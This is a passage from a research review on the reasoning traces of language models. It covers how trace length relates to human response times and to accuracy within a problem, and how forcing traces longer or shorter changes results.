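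DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that the study prompted to think step by step, still reached 0.20. The difference between V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, was not significant (p = 0.217). The study takes the higher figures for all seven reasoning models as a sign that their traces reflect the effort of thinking in a way ordinary text generation does not, but this is unproven for R1. The same test gives a highly significant difference between gpt-oss-120b and V3 (z ≈ 3.7), but those models differ in nearly every respect, not only in reasoning training.

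Model size did not predict how well trace length matched human response times. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss came second among single runs, ahead of R1 and Kimi K2, which are more than thirty times as large.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Averaging trace length over 25 runs significantly raised the correlation for gpt-oss-20b, from 0.41 to 0.55, and for Qwen3-32B, from 0.23 to 0.32. Averaging over ten runs also raised it for R1, but not significantly. Random error in either variable pulls a correlation towards zero, and an average over runs contains less random error than a single trace.

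When the model always chose the most probable token, it sometimes fell into a loop and produced an extremely long trace. For gpt-oss-20b, the standard deviation of trace length was 2,801 tokens with that method and 224 with sampling and averaging. Logarithms reduce the influence of such traces, and removing the worst of them made little difference, so the loops alone don't explain the gain from sampling and averaging. But the study changed the temperature and the number of runs together, so it doesn't fully separate their effects. Temperature does matter by itself at the extreme, since at a temperature of 2 the correlation for gpt-oss-20b fell to 0.22 and had not settled after 25 runs.

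At the recommended temperature, the estimate stabilized after 19 runs for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for R1. Studies that use one trace per problem therefore probably understate the match between trace length and human response times. A single trace is also an unreliable measure of a problem's difficulty, because chance has a large effect on its length.

Human response times are also noisy, which limits how well any measure can predict them. The study estimated this limit by splitting the participants into random halves and comparing the halves' average times, which gave a reliability of 0.861 after correcting for the smaller groups. By this estimate, gpt-oss-120b's correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 35% of the explainable variation in human times.

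Models and people also made similar mistakes. People chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, slightly below chance. The study interprets the shared errors as evidence that the models reason about the stories instead of recalling memorized answers. Some problems may also be ambiguous or have disputable answer keys. People would then hesitate, models would write at length, and both would often give answers marked wrong. Such problems are still difficult, but more reasoning would not help because the question itself is unclear.

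### Where the match weakens

Content moderation is a more practical test, because people regularly have to judge whether a post breaks a platform's rules. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* reports the same broad similarity for these dilemmas. It also warns, in agreement with Dujmović, that these correlations do not establish a connection between the algorithms that people and models use.

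The match is weaker on puzzles. Wang correlated trace lengths with human times across problems from H-ARC, a collection of human attempts at ARC puzzles. The rank correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five reasoning models he could compare, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. ARC was the most demanding of the seven tasks in the PNAS study, so a task can contribute to a near-perfect correlation across tasks even if trace lengths and human times correlate only weakly across its own problems. Wang also separates correct attempts from incorrect ones, which a correlation over average lengths cannot do.

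The match between trace length and human response time disappeared on the path-drawing puzzles of *SPaRC*, most of which QwQ failed. In tasks where the match is strong, such as small sums, models and people both usually succeed. The comparison is easier to interpret on those tasks than on problems that only models or only people can solve.

*Pseudowords as probes* reports no general match between trace length and human response times, but this is a different kind of failure, because an invented word involves little of the multi-step reasoning that the PNAS tasks require. People may hesitate over an invented word because it looks or sounds like a real one, and a model that reads tokens has no obvious reason to produce longer traces for the same words. If the match depends on both people and models working through several steps, it should be strongest on arithmetic and logic and weaker on tasks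 where people spend their time recognizing what they see.

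## Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

Comparing average trace lengths with human response times shows which problems take longer, but not whether a long attempt is more likely to succeed than a short attempt at the same problem. The two comparisons can give opposite results. In this invented example, a model makes four attempts at an easy problem and four at a hard one.

| Attempt | Easy problem | Hard problem |
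|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 tokens, right | 2,400 tokens, right |
| 2 | 600 tokens, right | 3,000 tokens, wrong |
| 3 | 700 tokens, right | 3,200 tokens, wrong |
| 4 | 1,400 tokens, wrong | 3,400 tokens, wrong |
| Average | 800 tokens | 3,000 tokens |

The model writes almost four times as much on the hard problem, which links length to difficulty. Wrong attempts at each problem also average 800 tokens more than right ones, so length is linked to failure even when the problem is the same.

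Pooling all eight attempts exaggerates the gap. The wrong attempts then average 2,750 tokens and the right ones 1,050, a difference of 1,700. More than half of that difference arises because the model writes more and fails more often on the hard problem. Comparing right and wrong attempts within each problem removes this part and leaves the 800-token difference.

Pooling problems can also hide a difference between right and wrong attempts. Suppose four people try each problem and succeed as often as the model did. On the easy problem, the three who succeed take 20 seconds each and the one who fails takes 10. On the hard problem, the one who succeeds takes 40 seconds and the three who fail take 30 each. Like the model, the people take longer on the hard problem. Their successful attempts take 10 seconds longer than their failed ones on each problem, but right and wrong attempts both average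 25 seconds when the two problems are pooled.

### People and models on the same puzzles

Wang looked for this pattern in the data that de Varda and colleagues released with their study of response times. The reanalysis covers visual puzzles (H-ARC), intuitive reasoning and relational reasoning. It leaves out arithmetic, because the reasoning models got every sum right. The main regression is

log t = α + βc + β′cM + δ + γ + ε,

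where t is a person's time or a model's token count, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The term γ takes a separate value for each problem, which removes differences in difficulty between problems, δ is a term for the agent, and ε is random error. The coefficient β gives the difference between people's successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and β′ gives how far the models depart from it.

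On the visual puzzles, where trace length was only weakly related to human time, wrong traces were longer than right ones by 1.47 to 3.13 standard deviations of log length in the four models with the most usable attempts. For people the difference was −0.10, meaning failed attempts were very slightly shorter. These figures pool different puzzles. With the separate term for each puzzle, β′ was −0.66 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50).

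Separate regressions for people and models are easier to interpret. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. Before adjusting for the puzzle, the models' failed traces were more than twice as long as their successful ones. As in the invented example, much of this larger gap comes from hard puzzles, which get longer traces and more wrong answers.

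Intuitive reasoning gave the same directions, with a β′ of −0.41, although the human effect alone was not significant (p = 0.087). In relational reasoning, failed traces were longer in every model when Wang pooled the problems, but successful attempts were longer for both people and models in separate regressions with a term for each problem. A joint regression on the 58 problems that people and models shared reversed the sign for the models and gave a β′ of −0.97.

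The reversal probably comes from how the joint regression estimates difficulty. It uses about 13,500 human attempts and only 348 model traces, so each problem's term mostly reflects how long people took. If a problem is harder for models than for people, the term underestimates its difficulty for models. The uncorrected difficulty can both lengthen traces and cause errors, which makes the two appear related even if length and success are unrelated among attempts at that problem. This explanation is an inference. It also applies to the visual puzzles, where the estimates from the separate regressions differ by 0.51 instead of 0.66 but do have opposite signs.

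The data contain one attempt per model and problem, so the models' figures compare a model that solved a puzzle with other models that failed it. The agent term can account for a model's tendency to write longer traces, but a puzzle may still be easier for one model than for another. Some counts of right or wrong attempts are also small, with QwQ solving only 20 of its 400 visual puzzles and each model making only five to eight errors on relational reasoning. The human data don't identify participants, so the human pattern could arise because careful people are both slower and more accurate, even if extra time helped no one.

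Some people kept trying for a long time before failing. In failed attempts at the visual puzzles, people made a median of 16 edits to the grid in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Adjusting for the number of edits halved the association between success and time.

### Several attempts by one model

Sampling one model repeatedly on the same problem gives a cleaner comparison of right and wrong attempts. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 attempts per question from four open models, on 90 competition mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond. They sorted the questions into thirds by each model's own success rate. The table gives the average length of right and wrong attempts on the mathematics problems, in thousands of tokens.

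| Model | Easiest third (right / wrong) | Middle third (right / wrong) | Hardest third (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron, 49 billion parameters | 5.3 / 11.1 | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 |
| Distilled R1, 32 billion | 4.9 / 13.7 | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 8.4 / none | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.0 / none | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 |

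Right attempts get longer from left to right in every row, and wrong attempts are longer than right ones in every cell that has both. A trace of about 14,000 tokens from the distilled R1 is therefore typical of both a failed attempt at an easy problem and a successful attempt at a hard one. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also reports that traces lengthen over the five difficulty levels of MATH and that wrong answers have longer traces.

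Each cell still mixes different questions. To hold the question fixed, Hassid and colleagues compared the accuracy of the shortest attempt at each question with the accuracy of the longest and of a random one. On the mathematics problems, the longest attempt was 12 to 19 percentage points less accurate than a random one, depending on the model. The shortest was 2 to 16 points more accurate on average, though QwQ's shortest attempts did worse than random ones on AIME 2025 (66.7% against 72.3%). So an unusually long attempt is a more reliable sign of lower accuracy than an unusually short one is of higher accuracy.

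The gap disappeared on the hardest third of GPQA questions, where right attempts were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer. GPQA is multiple-choice, so when a model mostly fails a question, many of its right answers may be lucky guesses, and their traces should look like those behind wrong answers. This is an inference, but it would also explain why the gap is clearer in mathematics, where a model can rarely guess the answer.

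A token cap can create part of the gap in length between right and wrong attempts, because an attempt it cuts off is both long and wrong. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, capped responses at 8,000 tokens. Their two 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged more than 6,000 tokens on wrong answers to MATH problems and fewer than 3,000 on right ones, so the cap probably ended many of the wrong attempts. Hassid and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding unfinished attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that responses close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but that among responses that finished well below the limit, longer ones were also wrong more often.

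Attempts can also be too short. Su and colleagues ranked ten attempts per question by length and measured accuracy at each rank, for two models on two sets of mathematics questions. The shortest attempts were the most accurate in one of the four combinations, the second shortest in two and the fourth shortest in one.

Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, sampled 50 traces for each of 30 AIME problems and grouped them by length. For many of the problems, R1's accuracy rose with length, peaked at what they call a "sweet spot", and then fell. In multiplication, R1 was correct at any trace length for numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed beyond twelve digits. The peak appeared only for sizes in between, where R1 sometimes succeeded. The best length also differed from problem to problem, so it can't be used as a stopping rule for other problems.

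In the largest comparison of this kind, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues tested ten models. They sampled 16 attempts at each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 GPQA questions, subtracted each question's average from its attempts, and dropped the questions that a model always or never got right. In most models, longer traces were less accurate on both sets of questions. The pattern was most consistent on the three hardest of six levels of mathematics problems. On easier problems the results were mixed, and longer traces from DeepSeek models were sometimes more accurate.

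Feng and colleagues also had a language model label each part of a trace as progress or review (checking, restating or undoing earlier material). In most models, a larger share of review was associated with lower accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where its attempts with more review were right more often. One weakness of the study is that most of the models produced their 16 attempts at four different temperatures. A high temperature might both lengthen traces and cause wrong answers, so length and errors could be correlated without either causing the other.

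### Proofs

These studies mostly score final answers, but a proof can fail because it leaves something out. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had ten models write one proof for each of 200 problems. The best model proved 59.5%, and four models proved 15% or fewer. Incomplete proofs were among the four most common kinds of failure, along with illogical steps, unstated assumptions and vague arguments. A proof that omits a necessary case is wrong and may be shorter than a correct one, so we should not expect shorter proofs to be better as a general rule.

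Proof lengths partly fit this expectation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), most models' correct proofs were shorter on average than their proofs overall, but the correct proofs of GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and some other strong models were longer. Gemini 2.5 wrote the longest incorrect proof, at 2,045 lines. The lengths exclude hidden traces, and the averages pool different problems. Strong models can prove theorems that need long proofs, which would raise the average length of their correct proofs even if shorter attempts at any given theorem were more likely to be correct.

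### Making a model write more or less

Stopping attempts earlier can lower accuracy even when longer attempts are more often wrong. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of finding the right answer in every 1,000 tokens, stops when it does, and submits a wrong guess if it has found nothing after 5,000 tokens. It solves 83% of the problems. All its wrong attempts are 5,000 tokens long and its right ones average about 2,300, so length predicts failure very well. Yet stopping every attempt at 2,000 tokens would cut accuracy to 51%. Long attempts fail more often because they are the ones in which the search has gone badly, but many of them still reach the right answer if they continue.

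Researchers have to intervene on trace length to measure what the extra tokens do. *s1* (2025) introduced budget forcing, in which the software ends the trace at a chosen limit or replaces the closing marker with "Wait" so that the model continues. Stating a limit in the prompt controlled length poorly by comparison. Across different stated limits, the model's traces on AIME problems averaged between about 7,100 and 8,300 tokens, with no consistent rise as the limit went up. When the software enforced the limits, the averages ranged from 1,024 to 6,330 tokens.

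In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that forcing models to write longer traces first raised their accuracy and then lowered it. They tested three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, appending "Wait" each time a model tried to finish. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as the average reached 15,980. Accuracy rose and then fell in every combination of models and mathematics questions they tested.

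Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain is a mirage. They picture the model's answers as points on a line, spread around a typical answer that lies a distance D from the best one. The reward is a bell-shaped curve centred on the best answer. If S is the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve, the expected reward is

(1/√(2πS)) × exp(−D²/2S).

The expected reward is largest when the spread S equals D². If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more spread raises the expected reward until S reaches D², then lowers it. If the typical answer is already close, more spread only lowers the expected reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that their smallest model's answers became more varied with each added "Wait", slowly at first and then steeply.

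The theory explains the shape of the curve, but "mirage" is too strong a word for the gain, because the models did answer more questions correctly. A mathematics problem also gives no partial credit for a nearby answer, so random spread is a less plausible way to reach the right one than it seems when answers are pictured on a line. The steep rise in the variety of answers is still a good reason to expect that repeatedly forcing a model to keep reasoning will eventually replace correct answers with wrong ones.

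Other experiments with forced lengthening report gains. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single new token that prolongs the trace, leaving the rest of a distilled R1 model unchanged. On GSM8K, forcing the model to continue with "Wait" raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the unforced model, and the learned token raised it by 4.2. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) appended words such as "So" and "Hmm" and reports stable improvement as the token budget grew. The effect therefore depends on the method of lengthening as well as the amount. These gains may fall on the rising part of the curve that Ghosal and colleagues found, but no experiment has tested this with the same models, questions and lengths.

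Using tokens for several separate attempts seems to work better than prolonging one. A new attempt doesn't inherit the mistakes of the previous one. Ghosal and colleagues report up to 22% higher accuracy from a majority vote over several independent traces than from one forced trace with the same total of 16,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that long traces can "become trapped in incorrect logic paths" and that majority voting raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%. Hassid and colleagues use the link between length and failure by running several attempts in parallel, stopping them all when the first three finish, and taking a vote among those three. This matched or beat a vote over all the attempts at every token budget they tried.

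Forced shortening usually lowers accuracy on problems that need several steps. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) stopped models that work with images and text at 300 tokens, and performance dropped. This agrees with the truncation experiments by Ballon and colleagues, in which most of a trace usually added to accuracy. Short outputs did better on tests of perception, however.

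Neither forcing "Wait" nor cutting off a trace shows what would happen if a model could plan for the length it was given. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem and estimating

p(correct | do(B = b), model, problem),

where do(B = b) means that the experimenter sets the budget B to b. If accuracy keeps rising with b, the long failed traces are part of a policy that pays off on average. If it levels off while traces keep growing, the extra tokens are padding.

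### Why failed attempts run long

Uncertainty may be one reason wrong attempts run longer. A model that has not settled on an answer may be less likely to write the closing marker, and its answer is more often wrong. Wang found that failed traces on the visual puzzles contained 0.43 more words such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than successful traces of the same length. This difference is small, and such words may only reflect a habit of style. Ghosal and colleagues also showed that longer reasoning can cause uncertainty, because forcing a model to continue made its answers more varied.

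The extra text in wrong attempts may result from an earlier error. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), most failures began early in the trace, and most of the additional length came after that point. The later steps followed plausibly from one another and were consistent with the original mistake. On relational reasoning, Wang found more repetition in failed traces than in successful ones of the same length. Hassid and colleagues found that wrong attempts contained more words that signal a change of direction in every model and benchmark. In mathematics, the distilled R1 averaged 352 of these words in wrong attempts and 95 in right ones.

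The best evidence that abandoned reasoning does harm comes from experiments that remove it from traces. Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the abandoned ones. The share of abandoned steps predicted failure in all ten models, more consistently than length did. They then removed an abandoned line of reasoning from traces that had ended in wrong answers and let the model continue from there. Removing the last such line raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% for R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Replacing it with a short summary gave most of the same gain in three of four comparisons, so much of the harm seems to come from the text itself rather than from knowing that the idea was tried.

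The experiment lacks a control. Every trace came from a failed attempt, so returning to an earlier point might help regardless of what the removed text contained. Deleting an equally long stretch of successful steps would show how much this helps. Feng and colleagues also present a selection test as causal evidence, but it shows only that a smaller share of abandoned steps predicts success. Choosing the attempt with the smallest share raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. The attempts were already finished, so the selection did not change any of them.

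Training could make wrong attempts longer, since GRPO's length bias favours long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues pooled whole test sets, so applying their evidence to attempts at a single problem is an inference. It could be tested by training the same model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, then comparing the lengths of right and wrong attempts at each problem. GRPO's bias is unlikely to be the only cause, because DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote longer outputs when it was wrong on relational reasoning. However, that comparison pools problems of different difficulty.

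The cost of continuing may explain why people differ from models. Wang draws on a rule from decision theory, under which it pays to continue as long as

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] > κ,

where V(sₜ) is the expected value of stopping with the best answer available after t units of work, and κ is the cost of one more unit. A person pays in time and effort, and may stop when success looks unlikely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning without a length penalty puts no price on a token, so κ is close to zero and even a slight chance of improvement favours continuing. That step is an inference, since Wang didn't estimate κ for people or models. It predicts that a length penalty in training should shorten failed attempts most on the problems where the model has the least chance of success.
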